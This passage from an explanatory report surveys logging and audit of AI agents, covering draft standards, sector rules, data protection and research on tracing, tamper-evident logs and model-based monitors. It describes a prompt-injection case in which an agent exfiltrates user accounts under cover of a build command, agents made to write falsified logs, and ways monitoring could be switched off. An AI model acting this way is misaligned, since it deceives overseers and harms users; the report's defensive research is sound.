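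The earlier ballot draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events to be logged by source. Some arise in normal operation, such as a software error, an unusual input, or a user's request and its outcome. Others come from automated monitoring, which might detect an attack or a gradual drift in the model's behaviour, or from human intervention. Dana's instruction and the final summary would fit under requests and outcomes. No heading covers calls to outside tools, so the six calls in between would have to be covered elsewhere, perhaps by the draft's separate traceability requirements.

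The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that this can change later. They add that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft European standard, has a more precise test for traceability. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such a log would help establish whether opening payment histories was part of invoice-assistant's job, but it might not show whether Dana, invoice-assistant or credit-checker caused this particular history to be opened. A security investigator needs to know more than the test requires, because the test comes from product safety, where the main question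 is whether the product worked as sold.

The European draft goes beyond the text of the Act in two ways. An "event" includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so an approval that never arrived could count as one. When a possible harm is irreversible, providers would also have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause, which would often take more than six months.

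Providers designing their logs now are working from drafts, and even a published standard won't protect them straight away. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews the standard and then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Until the standard is listed, authorities do not presume that a system built to it complies with the Act. Smith describes the European standards as the layer that connects the international technical work to the regulation, so following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would not bring this presumption.

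### Health records, brokers and the power grid

Many organisations already have logging duties that apply whatever software they use. These three American examples differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must record | Minimum period | Does an agent's tool call fall under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule, audit controls | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems that hold or use electronic health information | None stated for logs; six years for required documentation | Yes, if the call reaches such a system |
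| SEC Rule 17a-4 and FINRA Rule 4511 | Securities brokers and dealers | Listed business records, including orders and business messages | Mostly three or six years | Only if the call creates such a record or forms part of one |
| CIP-007 | Operators of North America's high-voltage grid | Log-ins, failed access attempts and detected malicious code on important control systems | 90 days | The log-in does; most of what follows doesn't |

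HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has the broadest audit rule of the three. It requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity", which clearly includes an agent opening a patient's file. But the rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so a hospital could arguably comply by logging everything a doctor's agent did under the doctor's name alone. A neighbouring provision requires a unique name or number for each user, which makes it hard to defend ten agents sharing one service account.

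The requirement to examine activity matters as much as the requirement to record it. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a case with the US health department. Somebody had used the login of a former employee at an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day for a year without being detected, which affected 80,000 people. The department found that the group had failed to review its records of system activity regularly, even though it had identified this risk for several years. The case did not involve AI, but an AI agent using a borrowed login would appear much the same in the records system.

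FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, requires firms to keep the types of record that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes. If a broker's AI agent reads market news, looks up a client's holdings, emails the client and enters an order, the firm must keep the email and the order, whoever or whatever wrote them. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep records of the agent reading the news and looking up the holdings. *Agent 365 Observability SDK and Custom Agent Telemetry*, an unofficial guide to running Microsoft's agent tools in financial firms, concludes only that session logs and records of tool calls "may constitute business records" when an agent performs regulated work, and tells firms to consult a lawyer. It recommends keeping the agents' sign-in logs for six years. On one common licence, Microsoft's audit log keeps records for only one year by default,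 so a firm that never changed the setting could lose records it needs.

The same guide describes Rule 17a-4 as requiring storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, which was the only option for electronic records until the SEC amended the rule in 2022. A firm may now instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, which is easier to combine with ordinary databases.

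CIP-007, a mandatory security standard for the grid, is much narrower. Its logging requirement is meant to help identify and investigate cyberattacks. If an agent signs in to a control system, the operator must log the sign-in, provided the equipment can do so. The requirement does not cover which readings the agent then looks at, so an operator could comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct what an agent did with a valid account.

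### Official guidance on agents

US federal agencies must follow more detailed rules, set out in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any people or other entities involved. The last item is broad enough to cover both Dana and invoice-assistant, so a line with only Dana's name arguably falls short. Another control, AU-2, lets each agency choose which types of event to log, so a tool call needs such a record only if the agency has chosen to log tool calls or the actions they cause.

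NIST's work on agents is less advanced. In August 2025 it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents working together. In 2026 NIST was still asking the public how to link an agent's actions to a person, as the concept paper by Booth and colleagues shows. The paper sets no requirements, but companies can expect any later guidance to cover delegation and audit trails.

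The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is more practical, with warnings about unmonitored tools and fragmented logs. It is not legally binding, but after an incident a court or regulator might well ask why a company had overlooked a published warning from several governments.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus after a conference that Singapore organised in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, universities and government institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Two of them, traceable identity and auditability, bear directly on logging. Traceable identity means that somebody can tell which agent acted and for whom. The report divides responsibility among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source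 projects, on the grounds that no single party can make an agent reliable and secure.

For logging, that division follows from what each party can see. The developer of invoice-assistant decides whether the program can produce a trace. Dana's company decides whether to switch the trace on, where to send it and how long to keep it. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes work from one agent to another, may be the only party that sees invoice-assistant hand a task to credit-checker. If that party keeps no record, the other two can't make up for it by improving their own logs.

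Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the principles vary in maturity. Some have tools that work across products, while researchers are still developing practices for multi-agent systems and the supply chains behind agents. The consensus is a statement by scientists, not a policy document. Its wide authorship is good evidence of what specialists think organisations should do, but little evidence of how many organisations do it.

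### Data protection

In the EU, every log that contains information about an identifiable person also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In a log of Dana's request, those people are Dana and any customers who are individuals. The company needs a lawful reason to collect their data and may collect only what that reason requires. It must delete or anonymize the data once the reason no longer applies, though the GDPR doesn't set a fixed period.

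The GDPR is also a reason to keep logs, because it requires security that matches the risk. A company that can't tell who opened its customers' files would struggle to show that it had met this duty. The difficulty is mostly in deciding how much to record and for how long.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise", and both specifically mention personal data law as a source of exceptions. Article 12 requires events to be recorded, but not the full text of every prompt. A sensible reading is that a company could keep identifiers, times and perhaps hashes for the whole period and delete the text much sooner, except where an investigation needs it. The American rules are less flexible for some records. If a prompt contains the only copy of an instruction that a broker must keep for three years, the broker can't delete it after 30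 days.

People whose data appears in a log may be able to see part of it. In 2023 a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer of the bank wanted to know who had looked up his data, and the EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the lookups, but not normally to the names of colleagues who had made them on the bank's instructions. If customer 4471 were an individual and made the same request, Dana's company would have to explain the purpose of the lookup at 10:02:38, but nothing in its finance log shows that purpose.

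#### Logging what employees do

AI logs can also be used to monitor staff. The leading European case on this kind of monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2017. A company had read an engineer's messages on a work chat account, found private ones to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him. Although he knew that the company banned private use, the court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his private life, partly because its courts hadn't checked whether the company had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages. The judges treated reading the content as more intrusive than recording that messages were sent. The same distinction exists in AI telemetry, between a record that an employee used an agent at 10:02 and a record of everything they typed to it.

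Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also use the provider's information about the system when data protection law requires them to assess privacy risks. The amended text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke (2026) still allows EU countries to have stricter laws protecting workers whose employers use AI.

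Germany's law is among the stricter ones. It gives a works council, the elected body that represents employees, a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that one company's works council had no such say when the company let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through private accounts, because the company couldn't see who had used it, when, or for what. An employer that moved staff to company accounts with central logging would probably have to negotiate with the works council first.

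## Experiments on capturing what an agent does

After deciding what to record, a company needs software to capture it. Instrumentation is code that runs inside the agent program and produces telemetry. Boundary interception records activity from outside the program, at a gateway, a network connection or the operating system.

Suppose invoice-assistant formats its reminders by starting a separate script, and a planted instruction makes the script fetch a payment history on its own. Instrumentation inside invoice-assistant would record that it started the script, but probably nothing more. A probe in the operating system would record that the script connected to the finance system. But the same server may be running twenty other jobs, so somebody would still have to work out that the connection was related to Dana's request.

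### AgentTrace: recording from inside

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that adds logging to an agent without edits to the agent's code. Python lets a program swap one function for another while it runs. AgentTrace uses this to put a wrapper around each of the agent's public methods, the operations that other code can call. If get_payment_history is one of them, a call to it goes like this:

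1. The wrapper assigns a span identifier and a trace identifier, then records a start event with the time, the method's name and a summary of the inputs.
2. It runs the original method.
3. If the result contains a marked passage of model reasoning, the wrapper cuts the passage out and stores it as a separate record.
4. It records a completion event with the duration and a summary of the result, and hands the result back to the agent.
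5. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so that the agent can react as it would have done anyway.

These records cover the agent's own operations, and others hold the text of prompts and replies. AgentTrace records calls to outside systems using OpenTelemetry code that modifies common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches. A web request to the finance system produces a span with the address, status and time taken. Shared trace identifiers connect all these records, so an investigator could go from a model's reply to the method it triggered and on to the web request.

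Some of the design suits debugging better than providing evidence. The method record has only a summary of the inputs, which may be little more than a count, so customer 4471 might appear only in the address of the web request. Engineers would want the agent to continue when logging fails, as it does here, because a full disk shouldn't hold up the reminders, but the agent can then open a payment history without leaving a record. Removing the reasoning also changes what the rest of the program receives, which could matter if later code uses that reasoning.

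AlSayyad and colleagues say that AgentTrace has "minimal overhead" because a successful call normally produces two events, which the program sends in batches in the background. That is plausible. *AgentTrace* clearly explains how to build instrumentation, but it reports no workload, timings or count of missed events, so it isn't evidence of how well the instrumentation works.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which describes software for checking AI bills, gives a rough idea of how much time recording takes. The software records token use inside the system that runs the model. Across five models, work other than running the model took an average of 54 to 66 milliseconds during each request. With one small model, the software needed another 86 milliseconds afterwards, mostly to check and store the evidence, for a total of about 152. The average request to that model took 18.78 seconds with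 recording and 19.19 seconds without. Recording can't have made the model faster, so ordinary variation on shared hardware must have been larger than the overhead. The variation also went the other way, with requests to another model taking 43% longer with recording in one round. AgentTrace ought to have less overhead, because this software does more than ordinary logging to make its token counts verifiable.

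### Token and delay records for tools behind MCP

ProMCP, a 2026 system by Anjum and colleagues, extends instrumentation beyond the agent program. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how it adds code at several stages between the agent program, its MCP client and the MCP server to record tokens and delay. If Dana's agent were slow, these records could show whether the delay came from the model, the connection or the server in front of the finance system. They could also show how many tokens the list of invoices added.

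To get this detail, somebody has to instrument the server as well as the agent. Dana's company could do that on its own servers but not on a supplier's. Wang and colleagues don't name ProMCP among the systems that record permissions, so it would be more useful to the finance director than to the privacy officer.

Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) took similar measurements of tokens, cost, completion time and success rate to compare models that use tools through MCP. They found that models typically returned only one tool call per reply, even when a task needed several tools. Dana's run made six tool calls in four model calls because two of the replies contained several tool calls. With one tool call per reply, it would have taken seven model calls, each of which resends the conversation so far. The finance system's log would look the same in both cases, so only records from the agent's side could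 explain the larger bill.

### AgentSight: recording from outside

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. Linux's eBPF feature lets an administrator attach small programs to these points in the kernel. The kernel first checks that they will finish and won't corrupt memory. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record what an agent does without changing its code.

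AgentSight collects two streams of data. The first is the text that passes between the agent and the model. This text is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL that handle it just before encryption and just after decryption. The second is a record of programs started, files opened and connections made. A busy server produces far too many of these events to keep, so a filter in the kernel passes on only those from the agent's process and its descendants.

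AgentSight then has to work out which model reply caused which action, and it uses three clues:

- **Ancestry:** the action came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- **Timing:** the action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

A second AI model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

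Zheng and colleagues write that these clues "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. Suppose one invoice-assistant process serves both Dana and a colleague, and two model replies arrive within half a second, each containing a request for a payment history. Two connections to the finance system follow. Ancestry and timing fit either way of pairing the replies with the connections, and the kernel's record of a connection has a network address but no customer number. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight matches an action to the wrong reply.

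To measure how much AgentSight slows an agent down, they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three tasks on a Linux server. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

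The average is 2.9%, which Zheng and colleagues advertise as "less than 3%". They report only three runs each and give no figures for the spread, so part of the 1.1-second difference in the writing task could be chance, since a model's response time varies between runs. The compiling result is probably the most informative. Compiling starts many processes and opens many files, which puts a heavy load on kernel probes, yet monitoring added only a third of a second.

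Three case studies show what AgentSight can capture. In the first, Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. Instrumentation inside the agent might have recorded only a successful build command. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty inputs. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by locking shared files. A log from any one agent would show only part of this conflict between processes.

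All three demonstrations used problems that the researchers had set up or knew to look for. Zheng and colleagues report no harmless tasks for comparison, so the number of false alarms a security team would get is unknown.

AgentSight's developers object to instrumentation mainly because it breaks when the agent's software changes, whereas the kernel's interfaces change slowly. This is a fair point about the action stream but less convincing for the text stream, which depends on particular encryption libraries and on the format in which a model service sends its replies. The developers also argue that a manipulated agent can evade logging in its own program but not logging at the boundary, which they call "tamper-proof". That holds only as long as the agent lacks administrator rights, because an agent with those rights could switch AgentSight off.

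### A gateway that labels each tool call

A gateway is a program that relays every call between agents and their tools. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) use one to solve a problem that neither traces nor ordinary logs handle well. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells a SIEM.

Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary telemetry can't in general show which delegation an action belongs to. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person to an agent. Suppose that Dana, while her reminders are in progress, also asks invoice-assistant to prepare a credit review of the same two customers. She has now made two delegations, and both tasks run through the same agent and read from the same finance system in her name. If one of them opens the payment history, the telemetry may not show which one did.

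Let *E* be the set of recorded events, *D* the set of delegations, and *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* the relation that pairs each event with the delegation behind it. Ordinary telemetry contains *E*, the causal links between events and the details of each event, but not *R*. The telemetry is identical however the events are divided between two delegations, so no one can infer the true *R* from it. For example, six events can be divided between two delegations in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all of which produce the same log.

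The result follows almost directly from the assumption that no field identifies the delegation. It means an investigator can't be certain, but one who knows what a credit review involves might still guess right most of the time.

The gateway avoids the guessing by adding the missing field. When Dana delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier tied to her verified identity and attaches it to every later tool call. If invoice-assistant hands part of the work to credit-checker, the gateway creates a new identifier that refers back to the first. It also translates each tool's operations into four basic verbs (read, write, share and invoke), so a single search works across all tools. When a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway records it as "unknown", so an unlabeled call can be told apart from one that was never logged. The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or documents.

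Auth0 and others recommend a session identifier, which does part of this job. But Mishra and Sharad point out that retries and sub-agents can spread one delegation over several sessions, and that a session number alone doesn't show which session led to which.

#### The simulation

Mishra and Sharad simulated a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to find out how badly guessing works. They ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each: parallel reads from several tools, work that agents hand to other agents, and trial and error with many retries. They gave 60% to 80% of the events a trace identifier to imitate a mix of old and new systems.

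Grouping events by trace identifier recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events for parallel reads and 4% for trial and error, because the work was split into a median of 35 and 55 unconnected pieces, respectively. For work handed between agents, the same method recovered a median of 100%, but only because the simulator happened to put each delegation into a single connected trace.

Methods that also used time windows did much better on this measure, with medians of 100% throughout. But the measure is recall, the share of the right events that a group includes, so wrong events don't lower the score, and a single group containing the whole day's events would score 100%. Mishra and Sharad measure ambiguity separately, and it ran into the thousands for some methods. However, their text attributes several of the figures to different methods than their results table does, so it is hard to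 rank the alternatives to the gateway.

Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the gateway's perfect score was guaranteed, because the gateway produced both the labels and the answer key. The score also covers only calls that went through the gateway, and they set the simulation to send 80% of calls that way. If each of Dana's six tool calls independently had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway, all six would appear in only about 26% of runs.

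#### The cost of the gateway

Mishra and Sharad also ran real tool calls through a gateway in a small local set-up, which produced about 70,000 events. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. They expect the increases in record size and delay to be larger with production volumes.

A gateway on another machine would be slower because each call makes an extra trip across the network. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) estimates a median delay of 62.4 milliseconds through a remote proxy, compared with 30.4 for a direct call to a server in the same region. Both estimates add an assumed network delay to a measurement on one machine. If they are roughly right, a remote gateway would add only about 0.2 seconds to Dana's run, even if the agent made its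 six tool calls one after another. She would be unlikely to notice, since model calls often take several seconds.

The gateway's labels should make the records easier to search. Mishra and Sharad counted 6 to 14 joining and matching steps to answer common security questions with ordinary logs, and 1 to 3 with the labels. They didn't test this with analysts, and the searches ran no faster. A call that bypasses the gateway produces no signal.

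### The payment history under each method

These researchers' designs indicate roughly what each method would record when Dana's agent opened the payment history, though none of the researchers tested an invoice assistant.

| Method | Likely record | Would it identify Dana? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace, inside invoice-assistant | The model's reply, the method call and the web request | Only if a developer added her name | What a separate script does once it is running |
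| ProMCP, at the agent and the MCP server | Tokens and delay at each stage | Probably not | Tools that don't use MCP |
| AgentSight, on the agent's server | The model's request for customer 4471's history, then a connection to the finance system | Only if her name is in the text | Work on other machines, including the finance system |
| Gateway, between the agent and its tools | A "read" of customer 4471's history under one of Dana's delegations | Yes | The model's text, and any call that goes around it |

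An investigator would want several of these records together. The gateway could show that the call belonged to the invoice task and not the credit review, and AgentTrace could show the model reply that led to it. AgentSight would show whether a script had made further connections. But the records would be hard to join without a shared identifier, and AgentSight doesn't add one to the agent's calls.

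### What 16 logging studies record

Few researchers have tried to combine these methods. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared the 16 that deal mainly with producing logs, including the four systems in the table. They used ten yes-or-no criteria:

- **Where the system records:** whole runs, single calls to models or tools, and communication between agents or components
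- **What it records:** context, inputs and results, measurements such as time and tokens, reasoning, and permissions
- **How it records:** instrumentation and boundary interception

Most of the systems record individual calls and their context in detail. Far fewer cover what a security investigator needs, judging by the systems that Wang and colleagues name under each heading.

| Feature | Systems named, out of 16 |
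|---|---|
| Communication between agents or components | 5 |
| Boundary interception | 4 |
| Permission information | 3 |
| Inside and outside views combined | 2 |

Three may be too high a count for the systems that record permissions. One of them, by Kaptein and colleagues, keeps the agent's identity and the path it took so that software can check the next action against a policy, but under Wang and colleagues' own definition, identities alone don't count as permission information. Wang and colleagues suggest that so few systems record permissions because somebody has to attach the permission to the action deliberately, whereas a program can observe its own inputs, outputs and timings as it runs.

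Links between agents get lost in a similar way. Invoice-assistant's log may show that it sent a question, and credit-checker's log may show that it received one. But if credit-checker received five questions in that second, nobody can tell from the two logs which one was Dana's unless both agents recorded a common identifier.

The two systems that combine views are Agent-Sentry, which intercepts an agent's sensitive tool calls before they run, and a design by Vispute and colleagues, which stores the agent's plan and evidence alongside operations visible from outside. Wang and colleagues propose that future systems routinely combine views and record in more detail when behaviour looks suspicious. Combining views is sensible, but the extra recording would start too late in cases like the calendar assistant, which read the planted invitation before it did anything suspicious.

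The survey is a better guide to research than to products, because Wang and colleagues excluded industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool. A commercial system could have all of these features and not appear. A "yes" in their comparison means only that a system records something, and they did not test how reliably it does so. AgentTrace and AgentSight count equally, although AlSayyad and colleagues published no measurements of AgentTrace.

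### From one agent to hundreds of applications

In all these tests, the researchers had already installed their software on the agent being monitored. A company with 300 applications must do this first. AgentTrace works only with agents written in Python, and only where the company can change how the program starts. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight with one agent or one team of agents at a time, and timed it on a single Linux server. Those tests provide little evidence of how it would perform on laptops or on servers where hundreds of people's requests overlap. If an AI assistant runs in its supplier's cloud, the company cannot install either tool. A gateway can cover such an assistant only if the supplier lets customers redirect its tool calls.

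Mishra and Sharad come closest to the scale of a real company, but their simulated gaps affect individual calls at random. Real gaps are more likely to affect whole applications. If 240 of the 300 applications use the gateway, coverage is also 80%, but the records may be complete for those 240 and missing for the other 60. An investigator who finds no entry for Dana at 10:02 then can't tell whether her agent did nothing or used one of the 60. Mishra and Sharad note that a company can detect missing records by comparing them with a list of expected tools. That list won't include an application that nobody reported to the security team.

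## Experiments on protecting and reading the records

Suppose the gateway recorded that Dana's agent opened customer 4471's payment history, and the customer complains a month later. The record helps only if nobody has altered it and somebody can find it among millions of others. Researchers have tested ways to protect records from alteration and to find the relevant ones.

### Storage outside the agent's reach

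The simplest protection is to send each entry straight to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a monitoring system with this design, in which agents can send events to the storage but can't read or modify what is already there. A hijacked agent might still send a misleading entry, but it can't remove the entries from before the hijacking.

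*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if one organisation runs both the agents and the append-only log, an outsider still has to trust that organisation. If customer 4471 took Dana's company to court, the company's administrators would have both a motive and the means to change the log.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the entries depend on one another. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row has a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the software computes from the other two and the row's content. Here are three entries from Dana's request, with invented four-character hashes (real ones usually have 64 characters):

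| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:14, listed unpaid invoices | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:02:38, opened payment history of customer 4471 | 3fa1 | b7e2 |
| 3 | 10:02:52, sent reminder to customer 4471 | b7e2 | 90cd |

Suppose somebody changes "4471" to "4417" in entry 2. A checking program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets, say, 6d08, which doesn't match b7e2. If the person also replaces b7e2 with 6d08 in entry 2, the program finds a mismatch in entry 3, which still contains b7e2.

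The chain alone can't expose someone who controls the whole log, alters an entry and rebuilds every later one. It also can't show that the last entry is missing, because no later entry refers to it. Anchoring, which means giving the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, addresses both problems. If an outsider has held the hash 90cd since 10:03, the final hash of a rebuilt log won't match it.

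The outsider could be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time; a transparency log, which is a public list that only grows; or a public blockchain, which is a database that many independent computers maintain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare these options in *Agent Flight Recorder* and find that only the blockchain works for parties who never agreed on an intermediary. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for internal audits, and say that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for a company with a regular auditor. Dana's company probably doesn't need a blockchain to settle a complaint about an invoice.

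### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built the blockchain version. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and which agent delegated the work. They left out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers from logging it.

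The recorder encrypts the content and stores it separately from the chain, which contains only hashes and basic facts such as the time and the tool's name. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive three keys and read only those events. That works while the company cooperates, but anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can read every event in it.

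A batch normally holds 100 events. The recorder hashes each event, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, represents the whole batch. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check one event without the others, using only one extra hash from each level of the tree. For 10,000 events, that means 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports for a similar system. Agent Flight Recorder combines each root with the one before it, so that a missing batch leaves a gap, and publishes the result on the blockchain.

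To test it, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated logs of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with the logs at ten positions. They also created conflicting copies of the log, which a dishonest operator might use to show different histories to different people.

| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Conflicting copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
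| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With chain and batches | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| Full system with anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event, as expected. There were no false alarms. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) in total, which Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as the overhead. Plain logging took 20 microseconds, so protection added about 27. Roughly one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a batch and sign the anchor. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

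Based on the computing work measured for 100 anchors on a test network, anchoring 100,000 events would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, somebody who took over the machine could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of records. An anchor every ten events would shorten this to ten seconds and cost ten times as much.

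The perfect detection scores mostly confirm that the code implements well-understood mathematics correctly. The overhead figures are more informative, although the only real agent data was 38 events from five coding runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare the recorder with a timestamping service, so their experiment doesn't show that the blockchain is worth the extra trouble.

### A valid chain can protect a false record

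These methods show that a record was not changed after it was written, but not that it was true or that nothing was left out. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't one of their goals, and that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

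Zhao and colleagues also prove that an auditor can never confirm the company's claim from the agent's own log. If the agent sent an unapproved email and didn't record it, the log would be the same as if it had never sent the email, so no method of reading the log can distinguish the two cases. An auditor can disprove the claim by finding one email that the agent certainly sent and that is missing from a complete list of approvals.

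In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with real agent programs. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false records. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They then kept a second log that the agent program couldn't touch. One part recorded every message between the program and the model, and another recorded the processes started and files changed on the machine. The second log was a hash chain, with timestamps from a public service. A script compared the two logs in both directions. Anything only in the second log had been omitted from the agent's log, and anything only in the agent's log had been fabricated or rewritten. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

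A harder test used 84 new runs of three agent programs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 66 records. The script found 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 original records. In an earlier test on five log formats, the script found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues reduced the false alarms to one by exempting more of the text that agent programs legitimately add to their own logs. A company would therefore probably need to adjust the script for each new format.

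The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model requests several, the program rejects the reply, queries the model again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its log lacked tool calls that the model had requested. In Dana's run, the second model call returned three requests at once, so a program built like SWE-agent would have discarded that reply and left no record of it.

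Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. The second log also takes up 1.08 to 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checks. But Dana's company already has part of a second log in the logs of its business systems. A nightly script could match the agent's six tool calls against those logs, provided the customer database logs read operations.

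### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues also asked three AI models and a panel of people to read the agents' logs without the second log. The models identified what had gone wrong in a run in 74% to 91% of cases, but were much worse at detecting that somebody had altered the log.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
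| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations largely because it tended to flag any record as suspicious. The changes were deliberately subtle, so clumsy tampering would probably be easier to spot, but careful reading still can't replace a second log.

Logs are easier to search when their records have well-defined fields. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in an artificial log and looked for the policy check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers chose the questions themselves. They also compared their system with a very basic log, so the gap would be smaller for a company that already has a good search tool.

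### Rules that choose what a model reads

A language model can judge an action in light of what came before it, but having one read every action is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues screen actions with rules first. A rule can match a single action, such as a certain type of command, or a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the task and the agent's recent records before the action runs, and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run.

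Zhang and colleagues didn't write the rules by hand. A model began with a single rule that selected every action able to change something or send information out. It then revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using mistakes from 80 practice runs. They kept a revision only if it raised this score:

*J* = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀

The detection rate is the share of harmful runs flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe runs flagged. *C* is the average number of tokens the review uses per run, and *C*₀ is that average at the start. Halving the original token use therefore counts for as much as detecting another 5% of harmful runs. Over the five rounds, the detection rate on the practice runs rose from 47.5% to 95.0%, and token use fell by 54%.

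The final test used replayed agent runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The test set included only runs on which an automatic check and a language model agreed about whether harm had occurred. It had 149 runs, 81 harmful and 68 safe, from tasks not used for tuning.

| Measure | Model reads every action | Original rule | Tuned rules |
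|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Model reviews per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
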